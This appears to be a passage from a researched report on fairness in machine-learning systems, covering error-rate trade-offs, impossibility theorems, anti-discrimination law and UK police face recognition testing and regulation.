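| Equal error rates | Y |
| Minimum level, at most 12% missed | X, Y or Z |
| Minimum level, at most 10% missed | Z |
| Priority to the worst-served group | Z |
| No group worse off than now | X or Z |
| Smallest gap at reasonable cost | Z if affordable, otherwise X |

The hospital should buy Z if it can afford to. If it can't, X is still better than the clinicians for both groups, so its eight-point gap is acceptable until something better is available. Y's gap of zero isn't acceptable, because it comes from missing more patients in A. Choosing between X and W is harder because each is better for one group, so the hospital has to compare the harms of each choice.

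### What each mistake costs

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) criticises the usual fairness measures for comparing the decisions that groups receive and ignoring the consequences. A calculation of expected harm includes both:

expected harm per person = p × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the share of the group that has the condition, FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

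The table applies this to three systems. In each, both error rates are two percentage points higher for one group than for another. The figures are the extra harm to the worse-served group per 10,000 people or attempts. The harm values are invented, and one unit is the harm done by an unnecessary follow-up scan.

| | Cancer screening | Police scanning a crowd | Unlocking a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
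| Cases the system should flag or match | 100 people with cancer | 10 wanted people | 9,990 attempts by the owner |
| Extra misses | 2 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Cost of each miss | 500 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Extra false positives | 198 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Cost of each false positive | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Harm from extra misses | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Harm from extra false positives | 198 | 10,000 | 20 |

The same gap does about 450 times as much harm in the police example as in the phone example. Most of the harm in screening comes from missed cancers, while nearly all the harm in policing comes from stopping innocent people. These results depend on how much harm each error is assumed to do. If a false alarm led to a biopsy that did 20 units of harm, false positives would do about four times as much harm in screening as misses. Someone also has to decide whose harm to count, because when police fail to recognise a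 wanted person, the harm falls on possible victims, who may belong to any group.

Changing the threshold can narrow one gap and widen another. In tests reported by *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the threshold brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero but pushed the gap in false negative rates towards 100 percentage points. British police have faced the same trade-off when choosing a threshold for face searches.

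Groups with equal error rates can still suffer unequal harm. If 5% of B and 1% of A have the disease, Y will miss 600 cases per 100,000 people in B and 120 per 100,000 in A.

The formula also applies when the hospital's options raise different numbers of false alarms. Suppose Z's false positive rate in B is two points higher than X's, and 1% of B has the disease. For every 10,000 people in B, Z would find four more cases and raise 198 more false alarms. Z would then be better for B only if a missed diagnosis did at least 50 times as much harm as a false alarm.

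### Why groups can't be equal in every way

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the condition. A system's predictive value is the share of the people it flags who have the condition. When two groups have different base rates, a system generally can't give them both equal error rates and equal predictive value.

Take two groups of 100 people and a system that misses 20% of the sick and flags 20% of the healthy in each.

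| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 50 | 20 |
| Sick people flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy people flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Predictive value | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The error rates are equal, but a positive result is much less reliable in the second group. To raise the predictive value of a positive result in that group to 80% without missing more sick people, the system could flag only four of the group's 80 healthy members. The false positive rate would then be 20% in the first group and 5% in the second.

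Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, in which PPV is the predictive value:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Chouldechova's figures show the same pattern, with false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rates were 28% and 48%, and the recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39%. The formula then gives predictive values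 of about 62% and 59%. A high-risk rating therefore meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the score's defenders said, and ProPublica was also right about the error rates.

The difference in error rates can still do harm. If courts added 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated high-risk, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. If a high rating led to help instead of punishment, the same difference could benefit Black defendants.

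Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability of having a condition. The first of their three requirements is calibration, which means, for example, that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the condition. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who have the condition, and also among people who don't.

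A little algebra shows the conflict. Let h be the average score of people who have the condition and k the average score of those who don't. A group's overall average is p × h + (1 − p) × k, and calibration makes this equal to p. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2:

0.5h + 0.5k = 0.5, so h + k = 1

0.2h + 0.8k = 0.2, so h + 4k = 1

Both equations hold only if k is 0 and h is 1, meaning the system predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The limit applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

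Both circumstances that create the conflict can change. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman, Furendal and Möller, 2025) discusses the philosopher Otto Sahlgren's "cautiously optimistic" reading of these results. Predictions can improve, and base rates can converge if, for example, a poorer group gets better preventive care. Recorded base rates can also be misleading. If police watch one group more closely, they will record more of its members' offences.

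Until then, someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that fairness doesn't require calibration. In the hospital, unequal predictive value is probably easier to tolerate than unequal miss rates. Doctors who know that a positive result is correct 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other can order a second test, but they won't usually retest someone the system has classified as healthy.

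### The case against levelling down, and the replies

The Levelling Down Objection is that equality has no value if achieving it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit named it in a 1991 lecture, as Temkin recounts in *Egalitarianism Defended*. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied it to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that researchers had adopted strict equality by default, without the measurement and reporting needed to justify the harm it can do. They proposed "levelling up", which requires a minimum level of performance for every group.

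Levelling down is easy to do by accident. A developer could turn X into Y by discarding one in twelve of X's correct positive results in A, which would cut the cases found there from 960 to 880. This would count as a complete success on any test that measured only the gap.

In practice, reducing gaps between groups has sometimes left people worse off. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) compared nine methods and found that those that equalised performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make the audiences for certain ads more balanced. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such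 as jobs, an outcome the settlement had no rule against.

One reply is that these are faults of particular methods. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a training method that narrowed gaps in error rates with little change in overall AUC, and without helping one group at another's expense. This result weakens any claim that narrowing a gap must do harm, but it doesn't help a developer whose only options are X and Y.

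Limited resources also make some losses unavoidable, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes these from losses that a fairness method causes. If a hospital has 100 places on a programme for very ill patients, giving one to a sicker patient takes it from someone else. The sicker patient gains, so this isn't like moving from X to Y.

Most egalitarian philosophers value other things besides equality, so they can consistently say that Y is better than X in one respect and worse overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) calls this the standard reply and argues that it is inadequate. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection leaves inequality very little weight even in such mixed views. Without settling this dispute,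 the hospital can judge whether equality is worth 80 missed diagnoses a year, and it is hard to see how it could be.

Inequality can also have bad effects that the miss rates leave out. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that egalitarians need to say in which ways an inequality is bad before deciding where it matters. Suppose patients in B learn that X's miss rate is three times as high for them, and 3% of the sick ones stop coming to the hospital. With X, the hospital would then miss 14.6% of B's cases, more than the clinicians miss now. This is the best argument against X, but it depends on how patients would react, which the hospital could try to find out.

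Refusing X might also push its maker to build Z. Waiting a year would mean 80 fewer diagnoses than using X, and Z would find 40 more patients a year than X. The wait would therefore increase total diagnoses only if it made Z available more than two years sooner. A short contract for X, with a deadline for improving its results in B, could put similar pressure on the maker without the wait.

Hertweck and colleagues think comparing groups is still useful alongside minimum levels. A minimum is all you need if you believe that serving 90% of a group well is enough, but if you see injustice when a system serves 90% of one group well and 100% of another, you should also check for equality. A hospital can use the minimum to decide which systems to allow and the gap between groups to decide what to investigate.

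### Who should decide

Developers usually set the acceptable gap themselves, often by adopting a legal rule or a convention such as ten percentage points. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to set the limits for a credit-rating system. Most of the limits they chose were below 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts typically allow. Some participants first asked for perfect equality, then relaxed this when they considered what was feasible. Participants tolerated less unfairness where they saw more harm, in line with the expected-harm formula.

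Twenty-six people are too few to represent the public, and the participants didn't have to accept higher costs or lower accuracy in exchange for their strict limits. They also applied their percentages to different measures of fairness, so the comparison with experts is rough. Still, the study shows that people outside the field can make and explain these choices. Luo and colleagues warn that adopting the most popular answer could build a society's prejudices into the standard.

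In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong (2020) treats the choice as political and proposes public deliberation based on "accountability for reasonableness". Under this approach, which comes from debates about health care rationing, decision-makers publish their reasons and hear challenges to them. In the hospital example, the patients in both A and B should have a say. Hertweck and colleagues observe that it seems unreasonable to impose levelling down on groups that reject it.

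Whoever sets the limit also has to decide how much proof to require. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends fixing the tolerable gap in advance and declaring a violation only when the evidence is strong, because a false accusation can be damaging. Suppose the limit is five points and a test of X finds its eight-point gap. With 1,000 sick patients in each group, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the gap is clearly over the limit. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 7.4 points, so the auditor can't declare a violation.

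This burden of proof favours the developer when a group is small. If missed diagnoses could kill people, the hospital could instead ask the developer to show that the gap is below five points. With 100 patients in each group, X couldn't pass that test either, so the developer would have a reason to recruit more people from B.

### What review, appeal and consent change

Human review can reduce a gap if reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Suppose clinicians recheck every scan from B that X marks as clear. If their mistakes were unrelated to X's, they would miss only 14% of the cases that X missed, and the overall miss rate would fall from 12% to 1.7%. But a scan that is hard for X is probably hard for people too. If clinicians found half of the cases X missed, the overall miss rate would be 6%, which is still lower than Z's.

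If 1% of the people scanned in B are sick, the clinicians would have to recheck most of 100,000 scans a year to find those 60 patients. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) examines how to divide cases between AI and clinicians when clinicians have limited time and the AI works better for some groups. Reviewers can also trust a system too much. Human review of the face searches didn't prevent the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks.

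An appeal reduces the harm from an error if the person affected knows about the error and can get it corrected in time. Someone who is refused a loan can appeal, but a patient wrongly classified as healthy has no reason to. Groups may also differ in how well they can use an appeal. If wrongly refused applicants get the decision reversed 80% of the time in group A but only 40% of the time in group B, equal rates of wrongful refusal would leave B with three times A's rate of uncorrected refusals.

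Consent makes a gap easier to accept when refusing is easy, as with a phone that also takes a passcode. Patients could choose between X and a clinician, but they would need the figures for their own group. For a patient in B, the relevant rates are 12% and 14%, and X's average of 8% would make X look much better than it is for that patient. Even accurate figures don't give a patient much of a choice if the only clinic nearby has replaced its clinicians with X.

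## Where have laws and public bodies drawn the line?

The law rarely sets a number for the largest acceptable gap between groups. Most rules require developers to look for gaps but let them, or later a court, decide which gaps are too large. The FDA's draft limit for pulse oximeters, a 1.5-point difference in readings between skin tones, is unusually specific. The best-known number comes from American employment law.

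### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted guidelines on the tests that employers use to choose staff. If an employer selected people from one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". For example, if a company hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The company may still have acted lawfully if it can show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business.

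The rule compares how often employers select people from each group, not how often they select the wrong people. A program that picked the best-qualified men and chose women at random would pass, as long as it accepted the same share of men and women.

The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If a company hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, although chance could easily explain the difference. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, although chance almost certainly couldn't produce a difference of 500 hires. The guidelines allow exceptions in both situations, so four-fifths is a rule of thumb rather than a legal limit.

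Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish its ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city sets no minimum ratio. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude the small intersectional groups most likely to go unexamined elsewhere.

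### The US retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths rule is one way to detect disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. People can show disparate impact without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. This matters for AI because few developers intend their systems to work badly for a group, so people harmed by most of the gaps described so far would struggle to prove intent.

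In April 2025 President Donald Trump used an executive order to tell federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close workers' complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds, which include many police forces.

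Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, saying that its screening software discriminated against him because of his age. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other older applicants to join the lawsuit.

People who believe a federally funded police force has harmed them have fewer options. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under the disparate-impact rules for funded organisations, so only the government could enforce those rules. Someone wrongly flagged by a face search would now need a different legal argument, such as unlawful arrest.

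Regulators have also used consumer protection law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and staff confronted innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, but the case didn't establish how large a difference would have been acceptable.

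### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or identify people at a distance. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also suit the people the system will be used on and the places where it will operate. Developers must check the data for gaps and for bias that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce that bias.

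The article therefore requires something closer to coverage of groups than to matching their shares of the population, but it doesn't specify how many people from a group are enough. It also regulates the data more directly than the results. The experiments on group shares showed that disparities can be large with balanced data and almost absent with unbalanced data. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to include its performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

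Developers need to know people's ethnicity to check results by ethnicity, but European data protection law generally forbids companies to use such information. Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes an exception when the information is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The developer must show that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access to the information, keep it from other organisations, and delete it after correcting the bias. The exception applies to sensitive categories such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex aren't in those categories, so developers have less excuse for omitting them.

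The exception lets a developer use sensitive information, but the developer still has to obtain it. A hospital that never recorded its patients' ethnicity would have to ask them, and they could refuse.

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They also agreed to extend the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, while keeping the test of strict necessity.

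### An international standard for measuring the gap

The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers how testers of biometric systems, such as face and fingerprint recognition, should define demographic groups and measure and report how performance varies between them. It doesn't set a limit on how large that variation can be.

A common method is still useful, because without one a company could report either the difference or the ratio, whichever looked better. But a system with a hundredfold gap could meet the standard if its testers measured and reported the gap properly. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

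### A test of the British police database

In Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, equality law requires police forces to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020 Ed Bridges won a case against South Wales Police in the Court of Appeal. The judges found that the force had breached this duty by never checking for itself whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex, but they didn't say how much bias would be too much.

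That question has since arisen over a much larger system, the Police National Database. Police can use it to compare a photo of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million photos taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 of these searches a month. The company Cognitec supplies the software.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that software on photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers from each of six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. The database included the person in only some of the searches. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one match above the threshold.

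| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very imprecise because the white rate probably reflects a single false positive. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is more reliable and very unlikely to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio was only 4.4, but the difference was 39 percentage points.

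The four-fifths rule would not have revealed the problem if someone had applied it to the share of searches without a false positive. At a threshold of 0.80, that share was 94.5% for Black people and 99.96% for white people, a ratio of 0.95, which is above the rule's four-fifths cutoff.

A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then found the true match for 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. Black people had also had the highest rate of false positives at a different threshold. This suggests that the software was worse at telling Black people apart, so a separate threshold for them couldn't have solved both problems.

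The real database also has about 100 times as many photos as the test database. The laboratory notes in a later report that false positives rise roughly in proportion to the number of photos, as long as the rate is small. At 0.85, the overall rate of 0.2% could therefore approach 20% in the real database if it contained the same mix of people.

### Who the false matches affect

A wrong match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photo. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would be wrongly matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. The table uses the laboratory's arrest counts and its results at a threshold of 0.70.

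| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women would make up 1% of the people police searched for but 9% of the wrong top matches. If police searched for equal numbers from every group, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top matches. The laboratory concludes that who police search for can affect the result more than bias in the algorithm. These shares depend on the test database having equal numbers from each group. A real database with many more white men would produce more wrong matches to white men.

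### How the police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

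Its documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month. The figures don't show how many of those possible matches were correct.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches in the laboratory, but in police use it cut the number of searches that returned any match by three quarters. Many of the lost matches may have been wrong. However, the laboratory used mostly clear photos, and a blurred security camera image can score low even when it shows the right person. The police could estimate how many correct matches the higher threshold loses by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds. If most of the lost leads were wrong, the higher threshold would have saved investigators' time as well as protecting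 innocent people.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the police's setting found over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, the share reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests the police were using one in that range. At those thresholds, false positives differed widely between groups.

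### The defence and the reply

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025. It said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and stressed that the software made no decisions. A trained operator examines the possible matches, then an investigator reviews any the operator confirms and looks for other evidence. The Home Office said these checks had always been in place, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system.

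Human checks can stop a false match from becoming an arrest, but they don't make false matches equally common across groups. If reviewers wrongly accept 2% of false matches regardless of race, a group with ten times as many false matches will still have ten times as many innocent suspects. To remove the disparity, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches for the groups the software misidentifies most often.

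Police documents from November 2025 recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, replied that the lack of evidence of harm was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. Early in 2026, their news organisation reported that a face search had confused two men of South Asian heritage. Police arrested the wrong one over a burglary that took place 100 miles away, in a city where he had never been.

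Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police have a stronger argument than convenience if the extra leads solve serious crimes, but that depends on how many leads are correct, and the published figures don't include that number.

In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. A regulator can't judge whether a gap is acceptable if the organisations that measured it don't disclose it.

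### The replacement algorithm

Some of the gap may have persisted because the police were using an old version of the software, 5.5, while Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by 2025. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* cites US test results in which the company's algorithms had improved since 2018 for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors.

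The Home Office chose to replace Cognitec's algorithm with one from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests says that Idemia's algorithm can run accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. By November 2026 the department was making the much stronger claim that the new algorithm was "without bias".

The tests can't support the Home Office's claim by themselves. National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the same volunteers as the Cognitec test, only 60 of whom were Black women. The laboratory treats a system as equitable if any differences between groups are statistically insignificant or have no practical consequences. A system can pass the first criterion simply because the test was small. Idemia's good results in NIST's much larger tests make the claim more plausible, but police will still need to check the algorithm on their own photos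 and at the threshold they choose.

The police were expected to start using the new algorithm in 2026, but the Home Office now says forces can begin to adopt it in 2027.

### What the inspectors found in November 2026

The inspectorate's report covered searches of stored photos, not live cameras. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays Guardian coverage, says that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. Some made too few enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded blurred photos and photos with several faces.

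These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, because it depended on investigators doing those checks. They don't show how often the checks failed. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, says that police didn't always record their searches. Someone could become a suspect without any record of why, which would make a mistake hard to discover or appeal. The article also cites the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% recorded before the brief change of threshold, although differences in photos, databases or settings could explain the rise.

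Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a suitable image. More searches will produce more false matches unless the software improves.

### The Essex trial

Live face recognition cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test its system with 188 actors, who walked past police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. The cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups, and identified men more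 often than women.

Most of the disparities described so far involve a system that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group, but here greater accuracy could burden the group. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people on a watchlist walk past, and the system identifies 60 of the Black people and 45 of the white people. Police would stop 15 more Black people than white people, even though the same number from each group was wanted.

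When two people have committed the same offence, neither their race nor a camera setting should decide which of them gets caught, even if nobody has a right to escape the police and victims benefit from every correct match. The difference in identification rates also multiplies any imbalance in the watchlist. If the watchlist contained 200 Black people and 100 white people, and all of them walked past, police would stop 120 of the Black people and 45 of the white people. The best remedy would be to identify more of the white people. Making the system miss more Black people would narrow the gap only by making it less effective, unless it also prevented false matches.

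False matches were rare. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If race had made no difference, the chance of at least four of the six being Black would have been about 4%. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this, but six people are too few to measure the gap.

Both results would make sense if the system gave higher similarity scores to Black faces in general, which would increase correct and false matches together. Wilding and Booth mention another possible explanation, that the developer had overtrained the algorithm on Black faces. If so, the gap came from how the developer used data on Black people rather than from a shortage of it. Wilding and Booth add that experts thought changing the settings could fix the problem.

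Essex Police paused its use of the cameras, worked with the supplier to update the software, and sought a further academic assessment. It then revised its procedures and said it was confident enough to start again. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objected that the force had scanned 2.5 million people before the problem was found, and had relied on the company's claims without testing the system. The force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026) lists as evidence the results of two US studies, which the supplier provided during the purchase. The Bridges judgment had already made it risky for a force to rely on a supplier's evidence. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO called on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist.

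### A limit of one false alert in 1,000

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the same technology on video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, it correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. The order matches the Essex results, but the difference between groups wasn't statistically significant. More of the Black volunteers had attended on the day with the best results, which contributed to the gap.

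The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 people who aren't on the watchlist should trigger an alert in most situations. The laboratory used this limit to judge false alerts for Black women, the worst-served group. The table shows its estimates of false alerts per 1,000 Black women.

| Threshold | Watchlist of 18,000 | Watchlist of 1,800 |
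|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 45 | 5.0 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 1.03 |

At thresholds of 45 and 50, the same algorithm fails with the longer watchlist and passes with the shorter one. The limit therefore sets a minimum level of performance for every group and does not restrict the gap between groups. With the shorter watchlist and a threshold of 45, about 51 of every 100,000 Black women would trigger a false alert. The test recorded none for white women at that threshold, yet the laboratory considers this setting equitable.

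A force can't meet this limit by causing more false alerts for white people, but nearly all the innocent people it stops could still belong to one group. The force could add a second limit on the difference between groups, but enforcing that would require a much larger test, because this one had only seven false alerts, involving three people, at a threshold of 55.

### The planned law

In November 2026 the government announced a law on police use of face recognition. It would replace existing rules that the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls a "vast patchwork system". Police would have to use face recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and any such technology would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. The announcement doesn't mention disability, although a condition that changes someone's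 face could also affect how well a system recognises them.

A new watchdog would oversee police forces and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government would also write a code of practice for police and another for businesses such as shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a public consultation, says the framework will also cover other public bodies and similar technologies.

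The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face recognition, so use of the technology is growing before Parliament has passed the rules for it.

Mandatory testing would make it harder for a police force to buy a system based only on a supplier's claims, but the announcement sets no maximum gap in performance between groups. It also leaves open whether police would have to publish the threshold they use. Without that requirement, a force could run an algorithm at a different threshold from the one a laboratory approved.

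William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, monitors police use of these technologies and supports the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what the tests of necessity and proportionality will be, whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise, and who will decide whether a particular technology is effective and acceptable. He expects the Police Reform Bill to provide the details, but the government had not yet put it before Parliament when he wrote on November 17.
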